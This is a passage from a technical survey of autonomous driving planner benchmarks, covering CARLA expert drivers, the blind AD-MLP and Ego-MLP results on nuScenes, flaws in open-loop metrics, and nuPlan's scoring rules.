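The best expert program for Leaderboard 1.0 could not handle the new situations in version 2.0. PDM-Lite, a hand-written program modelled on the planner behind the 2023 nuPlan challenge winner, can. It reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator and drives in the following steps:

1. It draws a dense path through the target points, and where an obstacle blocks the lane it shifts that stretch of the path sideways.
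2. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that they keep steering and accelerating as they are now.
3. It chooses a speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead.
4. It simulates its own movement at that speed and checks for overlap with the predicted road users. If there is any, it sets the target speed to zero.
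5. It converts the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

PDM-Lite has perfect perception, and Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that it also knows which type of traffic situation is about to occur and how the simulator has configured it, and that it applies special rules to some of these situations. A camera system could in principle estimate the positions of other cars, but no existing perception system provides this information about the situation in advance. They consider the approach workable for CARLA's small set of situations but unrealistic for the variety on real roads.

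Its scores depend heavily on route length. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured a driving score of 97 on Bench2Drive's 150 m routes and 99 on short routes with one situation each in Town13, a CARLA town. On the official validation routes in the same town, which average 12.4 km and contain around 100 situations each, it scored 40. It completed 92% of the distance there, but infractions cut its average penalty factor to 0.44. The effect was stronger for TF++, which scored 85 on the short Town13 routes and 1.08 on the long ones when trained without data from that town.

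Planners trained to imitate PDM-Lite also copy its habits. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked vehicle, so in the training data the car brakes for no visible reason. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the settings so that PDM-Lite braked later and more sharply, about 4 m from a pedestrian in plain view. Networks trained on this data hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while PDM-Lite's own rate of such collisions did not change.

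The choice of expert also complicates comparisons between planners. On Bench2Drive, TF++ had a success rate of 67%, twice that of the next best method. TF++ learned from PDM-Lite, while the earlier planners on the benchmark learned from Think2Drive, and Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to PDM-Lite being the better driver.

### Changing the scene in PlanT 2.0

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied what a network learns from PDM-Lite by training a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. They could then move, add or delete an object and see how the plan changed, which is difficult to do cleanly with camera and lidar data.

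PlanT 2.0 is one of the highest-scoring learned planners in CARLA. Its driving score was 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 1.5 km, where PDM-Lite scored 73. On the long validation routes in Town13, its Normalized Driving Score was 28.6 against PDM-Lite's 61.6, although it completed nearly as much of the distance. Its training data included Town13, and when the researchers left that town out, the score fell to 13.4. They suggest that the planner had benefited from training in the test town and that the remaining data was less varied.

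The altered scenes showed weaknesses that the scores had not:

- **Roadworks in another place.** When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, or to the edge of the planner's own lane, the planner swerved just as if the site were blocking its path. When they deleted the cones and left only the warning sign, it planned to drive straight through.
- **Roadworks too close.** With the car nearer to the obstacle than usual, the planner drew its usual lane change, too shallow for the remaining distance, and the path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the network had seen few other examples.
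- **A turned car.** The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic blocking the way round, then rotated it. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving in all four situations they tried, despite the oncoming cars.
- **A parked car about to pull out.** The planner slowed down before the parked car had moved, because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. When the researchers placed the ego vehicle less than 6 m away, the planner called for 36 km/h and a collision followed.

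The turned car is another case of causal confusion, like the brake light in the previous section. PDM-Lite starts to turn out only when the road is clear, so in the training data the road is always clear when the car is turned. The network uses the car's angle, instead of the traffic, as its signal that the road is clear. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already included shifted and rotated examples in training, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

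In the parked-car test, CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to set when the parked car pulls out. If the planner brakes too early, the car pulls out later than it ever did in training, and the planner then accelerates into a situation it was not trained on. CARLA always arranges the parked cars in the same recognisable way, so the planner can anticipate the event, which looks like good driving until the timing changes.

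Every training example shows a successful drive, so the planner has not learned how to respond to a crash and keeps accelerating. This can raise its CARLA score, because a car that pushes its way out of a collision can complete more of the route.

These tests mostly examined planned paths and speeds in a handful of scenes, so they don't show how often each weakness causes a crash. PlanT 2.0 also receives perfect object data. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that the weaknesses come mainly from the training data and PDM-Lite's behaviour, and that camera-based planners in CARLA probably share them. The second claim is plausible because many of those planners use the same expert, but the team tested neither it nor their proposed remedy of more varied obstacles and expert driving.

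### Rankings on different route sets

If a score measures driving ability, planners should rank in roughly the same order when the routes change. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues ran eight planners on four sets of CARLA routes and scored them all with the version 2.1 formula (*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, 2025). Routes are 100–500 m long in Town05 Short, 1–2 km in Town05 Long and about 1.5 km in Longest6. The 42 Routes set covers six towns in varied weather and light.

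| Planner | Input | 42 Routes | Town05 Short | Town05 Long | Longest6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data | 89.6 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 70.6 |
| PDM-Lite | Exact object data | 86.4 | 86.9 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| CaRL | Exact object data | 72.4 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 66.4 | 90.2 | 55.3 | 2.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Exact object data | 29.4 | 51.3 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
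| MTR+MPC | Exact object data | 28.5 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| InterFuser | Camera and lidar | 26.2 | 52.0 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| TCP | Camera | 20.2 | 45.9 | 14.6 | 7.1 |

PlanT 2.0, PDM-Lite, CaRL and TF++ take the top four places on three of the four route sets, but their order changes from set to set. PlanT 2.0 leads on two sets, TF++ on one, and CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, on one. Which of them ranks best therefore depends on the choice of routes.

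The most striking change is TF++, which is first on Town05 Short and last on Longest6. It completed only 4.6% of the distance on Longest6, about 70 m of a 1.5 km route, but 89% on Town05 Long, where routes are about as long. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion by Atasever and colleagues that perception and control errors build up over long drives. In the 2023 study, an earlier TF++ completed 94% of the original Longest6 routes, which had slower traffic. A fault in the setup of this one test seems at least as likely as a real weakness in the planner.

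On individual traffic situations, TF++ had the highest average score (55.9), slightly ahead of PDM-Lite (53.1) and PlanT 2.0 (53.0), both of which clearly beat it on the full routes. All eight planners did badly at getting round obstacles, with none averaging above 36. PlanT 2.0 scored 6.7 on a construction site in its lane, the situation it had misread in the altered scenes.

Planners with similar scores can also have different faults. MTR+MPC, which combines a network that predicts traffic with a conventional controller, averaged 30.4 on the individual situations, and Diffusion-Planner averaged 29.8. MTR+MPC covered more of the distance than Diffusion-Planner but broke more traffic rules. Diffusion-Planner comes from research on nuPlan, where it had been the best purely learned planner before CaRL. Atasever and colleagues ran it in CARLA without retraining, using software that converted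 CARLA's data into nuPlan's format, so its low scores may reflect the conversion and the unfamiliar roads as much as its planning.

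## Planners without cameras on nuScenes, 2023–2024

nuScenes consists of 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore, so a planner cannot drive in it as it can in CARLA. Its planning test scores three-second plans in open loop. By early 2023, research groups were competing for the lowest L2 error on this test. The leading entries included UniAD, a single large network that tracks road users, maps lanes, forecasts motion and then plans, and VAD, a lighter design that represents lanes and road users as lines and points instead of a dense grid. UniAD takes 48 GPU-days to train, according to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduces the rival planner UAD.

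In May 2023 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu got a lower L2 error than either, using a small network that receives no camera or lidar data.

### AD-MLP

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, described the network that other researchers now call AD-MLP. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the plainest kind of neural network. This one takes 21 numbers:

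- the car's position (two coordinates) and heading at four recent moments, which makes 12
- its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn
- the three matching accelerations
- three numbers that encode the turn command: left, straight or right

Three layers convert the network's inputs into 18 numbers, which give a position and heading for each of the next six half-seconds. The network has about 283,000 adjustable weights, and the team trained it on a single GPU. Its inputs contain no information about whether a car or pedestrian is in front.

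The researchers started with the recent path alone and added the other inputs one at a time.

| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Turn command | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | Yes | Not in the planning stage | Yes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| VAD (base version) | Yes | Speed and acceleration | Yes | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| AD-MLP | No | Recent path | No | 0.97 | 0.49 |
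| AD-MLP | No | Recent path, acceleration | No | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AD-MLP | No | Recent path, acceleration, speed | No | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| AD-MLP | No | Recent path, acceleration, speed | Yes | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The full version's L2 error is about 20% lower than VAD's, but VAD has the lower collision rate. Zhai and colleagues say they would expect this because a network that only continues the car's motion makes no decisions about traffic. The comparison with UniAD is less fair than it looks because the errors in the UniAD row are averaged differently, which affects the results considerably (see below).

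The last row also depends on information from the future. nuScenes has no navigation system, so the software derives the turn command from the recording. If the car moves more than 2 m to one side over the next three seconds, the command is "left" or "right", and otherwise it is "straight". ST-P3 and later UniAD used the same rule before AD-MLP did. The rule gives a planner more information than a navigation system would. A car rounding a bend at 10 m/s gets a turn command whenever the bend's radius is below about 225 m, so the command carries some information about the shape of the road. A car waiting at a junction to turn left gets "straight" until three seconds or less before it has moved 2 m sideways, so the command also hints at when the driver will go. Adding the command reduced AD-MLP's L2 error by 6 cm.

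### What a constant-speed guess scores

A planner with no weights makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose it assumes the car will keep its present speed and direction, and the test has ten scenes. In nine of them the human driver does exactly that, so the error is zero. In the tenth, someone steps into the road and the driver brakes at 2 m/s². After *t* seconds, the braking car is ½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres behind where it would have been, so the plan is wrong by 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. The average error is 4.67 m in that scene and 0.47 m over all ten.

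A second planner that detects the pedestrian and brakes as the driver did, but is half a metre from the driver's position at every point in every scene, would score 0.50 m and rank below the planner that didn't brake.

The proportions in the example are close to the real ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving. In the validation set, which the planning test uses, the software issues the command "straight" at 5,309 of 6,019 moments, or 88%, with 301 left turns and 409 right turns. Zhai and colleagues had found the same pattern in the training set, where nearly 70% of heading changes were within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

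Li and colleagues also ran the constant-speed planner on the real data, where its L2 error was 0.83 m. UniAD and VAD, retrained without access to the car's speed or acceleration, scored 1.03 m and 1.25 m. Li and colleagues computed all three errors the same way, and UniAD's 1.03 m matches the figure in the first table only by coincidence. The comparison is a bit harsh on the camera systems, which have to estimate speed from images while the constant-speed planner is given the exact speed. Still, it means a camera planner had to extract quite a lot from images just to match a planner that used only the car's current speed.

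### Four scores for one planner

nuScenes had no official scoring software for planning, so groups wrote their own, and the versions disagreed. UniAD's code averages the errors at one, two and three seconds. In the code that ST-P3 and VAD use, the "error at two seconds" is the average over all four half-second steps up to that point, and the "error at three seconds" is the average over all six. Averaging the three reported errors then counts the early steps repeatedly, which gives the first second of the plan 61% of the total weight and the last second 11%.

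Errors nearly always grow with time, so including earlier time steps in the average lowers the score. The constant-speed planner in the example would score 0.21 m instead of 0.47 m for the same ten plans. UniAD's published plans score 1.03 m under its own rule and 0.69 m under ST-P3's. AD-MLP used ST-P3's rule, so its results should be compared with 0.69 m. Its full version still clearly beats that score, but the version that knows only the recent path scores 0.97 m and does not beat UniAD, although the first table suggests it does.

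The collision rate has worse problems. To compute it, the evaluation software draws other road users onto an overhead grid of 0.5 m cells and checks whether the planned car overlaps an occupied cell. Rounding to whole cells can make a parked car appear slightly larger than it is. Zhai and colleagues ran the recorded human drives through this check and found that about 2% of them counted as collisions, although nobody had hit anything. With 0.6 m cells, the share in the validation set rose to 3%. In one of their examples, 0.1 m cells eliminated the false collision.

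The planners themselves have collision rates well below 1%, so the grid is coarse compared with what it has to measure. The gaps between planners are smaller still. VAD's advantage over AD-MLP, 0.14% against 0.19%, comes to two or three plans out of 4,819. (AD-MLP's training even used the same grid. It gave half weight to examples in which the planned point already fell in the human's cell, so that training would concentrate on the others and the collision rate would come down.)

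Li and colleagues found two further faults in the code. It kept the planned car pointing in its original direction for the whole three seconds, even in a turn, which produced both false collisions and missed ones. It also scored each half-second step separately, so a plan that hit a car only at the last of six steps counted as one sixth of a collision. They rewrote the collision check to use 0.1 m grid cells, turn the car along its path, and count any plan that hit something as one collision.

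UniAD has a further complication of its own. After the network has made its plan, an optimisation step pushes the path away from other road users. With these choices the same published planner gets four different scores:

| How UniAD was scored | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD's own averaging | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| ST-P3's averaging | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues' code, with the optimisation step | 0.77 | 0.51 |
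| Li and colleagues' code, without the optimisation step | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Some published comparisons mixed results computed under different rules. Others used ST-P3 as a baseline, but ST-P3's data contained a mistake. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, so moments in the last three seconds have no complete recorded future to compare with. Other groups left these moments out, while ST-P3's code filled the gap with positions from a different scene. The number of test moments also varied. Li and colleagues kept 5,119 of the 6,019, and Zhai and colleagues counted 4,819.

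### Ego-MLP and the blank images

Li and colleagues' one objection to AD-MLP was that its input included the car's recent positions, which a human driver had produced and which, they say, no earlier planner had used. They built a version without them, called Ego-MLP, which takes only the speed, acceleration, heading and turn command. They also built a simple camera planner, BEV-Planner, which converts images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map and predicts a path from it, without being trained to locate objects or lanes. They then scored all the planners with the same program.

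Data about the car's own motion can enter a camera planner at the planning stage, which was well known, or at the image-processing stage. UniAD and VAD both use BEVFormer to process images, and BEVFormer uses the car's motion to line up successive images. The motion data barely improves perception (BEVFormer's detection score is 51.7 with it and 51.5 without), so researchers had paid little attention to its use there.

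| Planner | Where the ego state enters | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Road-boundary rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Image processing (as released) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Image processing and planning | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Image processing | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Image processing and planning | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
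| BEV-Planner | Nowhere | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
| BEV-Planner++ | Image processing and planning | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| Ego-MLP | It is the only input, with the turn command | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Constant speed | Speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

Ego-MLP matches the lowest L2 error in the table. UniAD and VAD come close to that error only when their planning stage also receives the ego state. VAD's error falls by more than two thirds between its first row and its third, with no change to its cameras. Li and colleagues concluded that planners given the ego state cannot be compared with one another on nuScenes, because the rest of the design hardly affects the result.

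Camera images alone do contain much of the information needed to plan on nuScenes. BEV-Planner receives no data on the car's motion, yet its error of 0.55 m is lower than that of the constant-speed planner, which is given the exact speed. When the planner also receives the ego state, it seems to stop using the information in the images. Li and colleagues observed that BEV-Planner++, which receives the ego state, trained very quickly. Its feature map was most active right around the car, often behind it, whereas the map of the version without ego state was most active on the road ahead. They suspect that BEV-Planner++ learned almost nothing useful from the images.

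They tested this more directly on the released VAD with the ego state in its planning stage. First they corrupted the images with simulated snow, fog, glare and rain, and finally replaced every image with a blank one. Then they left the images unchanged and altered the speed given to the planner.

| Change to VAD's input | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Object detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
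| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 45.5 |

When given blank images, VAD detects nothing, and its L2 error rises by 9 cm. Its collision rate is slightly lower in rain than in clear weather.

Blanking the images raised the share of plans that hit something within three seconds from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from roughly 34 to 62 of 5,119 plans. So the cameras were preventing some collisions, though too few for the average to show it clearly. VAD can plan from images when it has no ego state. When Li and colleagues blanked the images for that version, its L2 error rose from 1.25 m to 4.33 m and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%.

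The speed test alone is limited evidence against VAD, because any sensible planner has good reason to trust its speedometer and will go wrong if it reads zero on a moving car. The stronger evidence is that VAD's plan shifts by metres in response to a false speed, even though its images show the road moving past, and hardly changes when the images are removed.

### The road-boundary rate

Neither L2 error nor collision rate measures whether a plan crosses a road boundary. Li and colleagues added a third metric, the curb collision rate, which is the share of plans that cross one. They checked for crossings on a 0.1 m grid, as they did for collisions. The ideal value is not exactly zero, because some boundaries marked in nuScenes are drivable and human drivers occasionally cross them.

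On this measure, the blind planner no longer matches the planners that use cameras. Within three seconds, 6.6% of Ego-MLP's plans cross a boundary, compared with 5.1% of VAD's and 3.2% of UniAD's (in the versions with ego state in both places). The constant-speed planner crosses on 15.7%, as expected, because it never steers.

Having cameras does not by itself give a planner a lower boundary rate. BEV-Planner has cameras and does worse than Ego-MLP, with or without the ego state. UniAD and VAD, unlike BEV-Planner, are also trained on lane maps. When Li and colleagues added map training to BEV-Planner, its boundary rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. Map training cut the collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight stretches from 0.40% to 0.91%. The overall collision rate rose because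 about 87% of the test is straight. A team that relied on the standard scores, L2 error and collision rate, would therefore have left out map training.

UniAD's optimisation step shows the same conflict between measures. It moves the path away from other road users and lowers the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it ignores road boundaries, and the boundary rate rises from 1.72% to 7.83%. In one scene that Li and colleagues show, the step steers the car to the edge of the road to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

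A planner can also do well on the new measure by standing still. When VAD was told that its speed was zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its boundary rate fell to 1.23%, about half its normal rate, despite an L2 error of 6.16 m. A milder form of this happened when VAD had neither ego state nor images. Its overall boundary rate was 3.81%, practically the same as with images (3.82%), but its rate on turns rose from 9.1% to 17.6%, while its rate on straight stretches fell from 3.1% to 1.7% because the planner now just drove cautiously forward. (The supplement's table swaps the labels for turns and straight driving, but only this reading fits the text and the overall averages.) Li and colleagues accept that the measure is better at catching bad plans than at recognising good ones, and that open-loop testing still hides compounding error.

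### Whether the data or the method is at fault

None of these researchers claimed that driving without perception works. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP "an impractical toy" and expect planners that use perception to prevail. Their criticism of the test could mean either that comparing plans with recordings can't measure driving, or that nuScenes is a poor set of recordings for the comparison.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* argues for the second. Its answer to the question whether open-loop evaluation is meaningless is a plain no. In straight scenes it's unsurprising that extrapolation is enough, the argument goes, but on turns the scores do reveal how hard the task is and how methods differ, and a quick test is valuable to people who develop algorithms. As evidence, the paper splits the results by turn command (using UniAD's averaging):

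| Planner | Straight: L2 (m) | Left: L2 (m) | Right: L2 (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| VAD | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| UAD | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.16 |

The errors are larger on turns, as claimed. The claim about differences between methods is less well supported, because the planners' errors are closer together on turns than on straight roads. UniAD's error is 21 cm smaller than VAD's on straight roads and 1 cm larger on left turns. Collision rates differ more on turns, but the data include few turns. UniAD's 0.55% collision rate on left turns amounts to fewer than two of 301 plans.

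Another of the paper's tables supports its position better. With the ego state in its planning stage, UAD has an L2 error of 0.30 m, a collision rate of 0.22% and a boundary rate of 1.13%, compared with 0.35 m, 0.37% and 2.93% for Ego-MLP. The gain in L2 error is small, but a planner with cameras can evidently beat one without them on all three measures, even on nuScenes. UAD also drove much better than VAD in CARLA, with a driving score of 71.6 against 30.3 on the Town05 Long routes, so for this pair the offline ranking matches the driving results.

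### AD-MLP at the wheel

Jia and colleagues tested AD-MLP on Bench2Drive in 2024. They retrained it on 950 clips of simulated driving, measured its L2 error over two seconds on another 50 clips, and then had it drive the benchmark's 220 routes. They did the same for several camera-based planners.

| Planner | L2 error (m) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 18.05 | 0.00 |
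| UniAD (base version) | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.36 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 42.35 | 15.00 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.22 | 33.08 |
| TCP, path version | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.00 |
| TCP, path version without expert features | 1.96 | 49.30 | 20.45 |

AD-MLP finished none of the 220 routes without a fault. Its 18 points were partial credit for distance covered. Jia and colleagues report that it typically failed early and got stuck. Its success rate was zero for merging, overtaking, emergency braking and giving way.

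The blind planner's L2 error was among the best on nuScenes but the worst by a wide margin on Bench2Drive, even though this test was also open-loop. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to Bench2Drive's more varied driving, which includes many more turns. Every Bench2Drive clip also contains a situation to which the expert must react, and which is hard to predict from the car's past motion. These results support the view that the nuScenes recordings were a large part of the problem.

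Among the planners that had learned something from their sensors, L2 error was a poor guide to who drove well. Jia and colleagues give UniAD and VAD as an example of this mismatch, but in their own table UniAD has the lower L2 error and also drives better. TCP is a better example. Its L2 error is more than twice UniAD's, yet it completed nearly twice as many routes. Part of TCP's advantage comes from training it to imitate the simulated expert's internal features as well as its path, which UniAD didn't do. Without that help, TCP had an L2 error of 1.96 m and still drove better than UniAD. Jia and colleagues conclude that a very high L2 error is a sign that something has gone wrong, but that a low one can't rank good planners.

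Later papers use AD-MLP's result as a low baseline. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) still lists it, with a driving score of 18.05 and a success rate of 0%, against 86.97 and 72% for its own planner. *MOVER* (2026) reports 96.61 and 90% on the same routes. These scores are only loosely comparable, because later planners learned from a better expert and, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains, Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols that treat slow driving differently and give the same planner different scores. Neither difference is likely to account for the gap of nearly 80 points between AD-MLP and MOVER.

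### nuScenes scores after the critique

Li and colleagues advised the field to put better datasets and measures ahead of new records on nuScenes. Researchers have followed part of this advice. The UAD paper adopted the road-boundary rate, and several papers now report turns separately. But new records are still being reported. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their planner, AdaptiveAD, "sets a new state of the art" on nuScenes with an L2 error of 0.47 m. Their comparison includes UniAD at 0.73 m and VAD at 0.61 m but leaves out Ego-MLP, which scored 0.35 m in 2023. Such numbers rarely transfer between papers. VAD's error, for example, is 0.37 m and 0.72 m in the two versions of Li and colleagues' paper. Without Ego-MLP in the table, readers can't tell how much of its lead would remain in a common test.

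The omission is odd because AdaptiveAD's purpose is to reduce dependence on the ego state. It makes one plan from the scene, with the ego state kept out of the image processing, and another mainly from the car's motion, and a separate network merges the two plans. Tang and colleagues then repeated the altered-speed test, and also tested on NAVSIM and in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD: L2 (m) | AdaptiveAD: L2 (m) | VAD: Bench2Drive driving score | AdaptiveAD: Bench2Drive driving score |
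| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Halved | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.14 | 9.42 |

AdaptiveAD does better than VAD in every row, but it also has a better normal score, and relative to that score a wrong speed hurts it almost as much. Setting the speed to zero multiplies VAD's L2 error by 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7. AdaptiveAD's L2 error is clearly steadier only at 100 m/s, a speed no car in the data reaches. Halving the speed multiplies both planners' L2 error by five but lowers their closed-loop driving scores, which nuScenes could not provide, by only about 7%. The open-loop error was therefore misleading even as a measure of how much a wrong speed matters.

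## The rule-based winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge

Unlike nuScenes, nuPlan can score a planner in both open loop and closed loop on the same recordings. Motional, the company behind both datasets, ran a public competition on nuPlan in 2023, and a team from the University of Tübingen and Bosch won it with a planner that followed hand-written rules. The team's experiments showed that a planner could score near the top in open loop and badly in closed loop, or the reverse.

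nuPlan (2023), the software's documentation, sets out the rules of the competition. Entrants submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on drives that they had kept secret. Each test drive, or scenario, lasts up to 15 seconds and belongs to one of 14 types, such as starting a left turn, changing lane or waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Ten times per simulated second, the planner receives the current scene and the past two seconds, and it must return a plan for the next eight. The organisers ran every entry in open loop, in closed loop with non-reactive traffic and in closed loop with reactive traffic. They ranked the entries by the average of the three scores.

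### The open-loop score

The open-loop test compares each plan with the human driver's path over the next 3, 5 and 8 seconds, using one point per second. It computes the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE), as well as the average and final heading errors, which measure how much the car's planned direction differs from the human's.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula that converts an error *e* into a grade between 0 and 1:

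$$\text{grade}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)$$

The limit e_max is 8 m for the two distances and 0.8 radians (about 46°) for the two headings. The open-loop score (OLS) for a scenario is the weighted average of the four grades, in which each heading grade counts twice as much as each distance grade. A planner with an ADE of 1.6 m, an FDE of 4 m and heading errors of 0.04 and 0.08 radians gets grades of 0.8, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9, which average to 0.83, or 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

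The score also includes one penalty, for misses. A plan is a miss if it strays more than 6 m from the human's path within 3 seconds, 8 m within 5 seconds or 16 m within 8 seconds. If more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, the scenario scores 0.

This rule heavily penalizes planners that choose a different speed from the human. A plan that stays 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) slower than the human is 10 m behind after 5 seconds, which makes it a miss. A planner that produces such plans throughout a scenario scores 0, even if it stays in the middle of the lane and the human was speeding.

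The sources disagree about how the grades are calculated. nuPlan's documentation describes them as all-or-nothing, with 1 for an average error under the limit and 0 for anything over it, but the competition results fit the graded formula better. The winner's average FDE grade was 0.60. Under the all-or-nothing rule, its average final error would have exceeded 8 m in 40% of scenarios. The three miss limits average 10 m, so most of those scenarios should have failed the miss test too, but only about 4% of all its scenarios did.

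### The closed-loop score

Both closed-loop tests use the closed-loop score (CLS), which combines four penalties and four graded qualities in the general form described in the first section.

| Part | Role | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At-fault collisions | Penalty | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for hitting one object such as a cone |
| Drivable area | Penalty | 0 if a corner of the car is ever more than 0.3 m outside it |
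| Driving direction | Penalty | 0 for more than 6 m against the traffic, 0.5 for more than 2 m |
| Making progress | Penalty | 0 for less than 20% of the human's progress |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | 0 if the car is ever less than 0.95 seconds from a collision at current speeds and headings, otherwise 1 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Distance along the route as a share of the human's, at most 1 |
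| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the size and duration of any speeding |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning rate exceeds limits taken from human driving, otherwise 1 |

The software counts a collision as the ego vehicle's fault if the vehicle runs into something ahead of it, but not if it is hit from behind or is standing still.

A very timid planner can score well under these rules. Suppose a car covers only a quarter of the human's distance but does nothing else wrong. It passes the 20% threshold, so every penalty factor is 1, and its score is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.77. Karnchanachari and colleagues, who built the benchmark, acknowledge that its measures reward conservative driving, and that a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a human.

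### The Intelligent Driver Model

The simplest serious planner supplied with nuPlan, the IDM planner, has no trained parts. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes towards the goal and takes their centreline as its path. The Intelligent Driver Model then sets the car's acceleration:

$$\dot v = a\,(1-F-G),\qquad F=(v/v_0)^{\delta},\qquad G=(s^*/s)^2,\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

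Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed on an empty road (the speed limit), s the gap to the car ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The term F reduces the acceleration as the car nears the speed limit. The term G compares the gap with s\*, the formula's safe gap, which grows with v and Δv.

Dauner and colleagues list the settings they used for this planner: a maximum acceleration a of 1 m/s², a braking rate b of 3 m/s², a minimum gap s₀ of 1 m, a time gap T of 1.5 seconds, and δ = 4. Take a car that travels at 10 m/s where the limit is 12.5 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 8 m/s. The safe gap is

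$$s^*=1+10\times1.5+\frac{10\times2}{2\sqrt{1\times3}}\approx 21.8\ \text{m},$$

and the acceleration is 1 − 0.8⁴ − (21.8/20)² ≈ 1 − 0.41 − 1.19 ≈ −0.6 m/s², so the car brakes gently. With a gap of 30 m the result is close to zero, and the car holds its speed. On an empty road the last term disappears and the car accelerates at about 0.6 m/s². At a red light, the planner treats the junction as a stationary obstacle, and the same formula brings the car to a stop.

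### Planners with opposite scores

The benchmark's own baselines already ranked in opposite order on open-loop and closed-loop scores. Karnchanachari and colleagues reported an open-loop score of 30 and closed-loop scores of 73 and 76 for the IDM planner. UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, had an open-loop score of 90 and closed-loop scores of 68 and 67. These are averages, and scores varied widely between types of scenario. With non-reactive traffic, the IDM planner scored 97 when the car was stationary in traffic but 30 when the human driver had been waiting for a pedestrian to cross. UrbanDriver scored 94 and 22 in the same scenarios.

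The Tübingen team ran a wider comparison on 1,118 validation scenarios. These are its results for five planners, where the two closed-loop scores (with and without reactive traffic) are given as a range:

| Planner | How it plans | OLS | CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM planner | Rules | 38 | 76–77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92–93 |
| GC-PGP | Network that receives lanes, traffic and ego state | 83 | 55–59 |
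| PDM-Open | Network that receives the centreline and ego state only | 86 | 50–54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a learned correction to its later waypoints | 84 | 92–93 |

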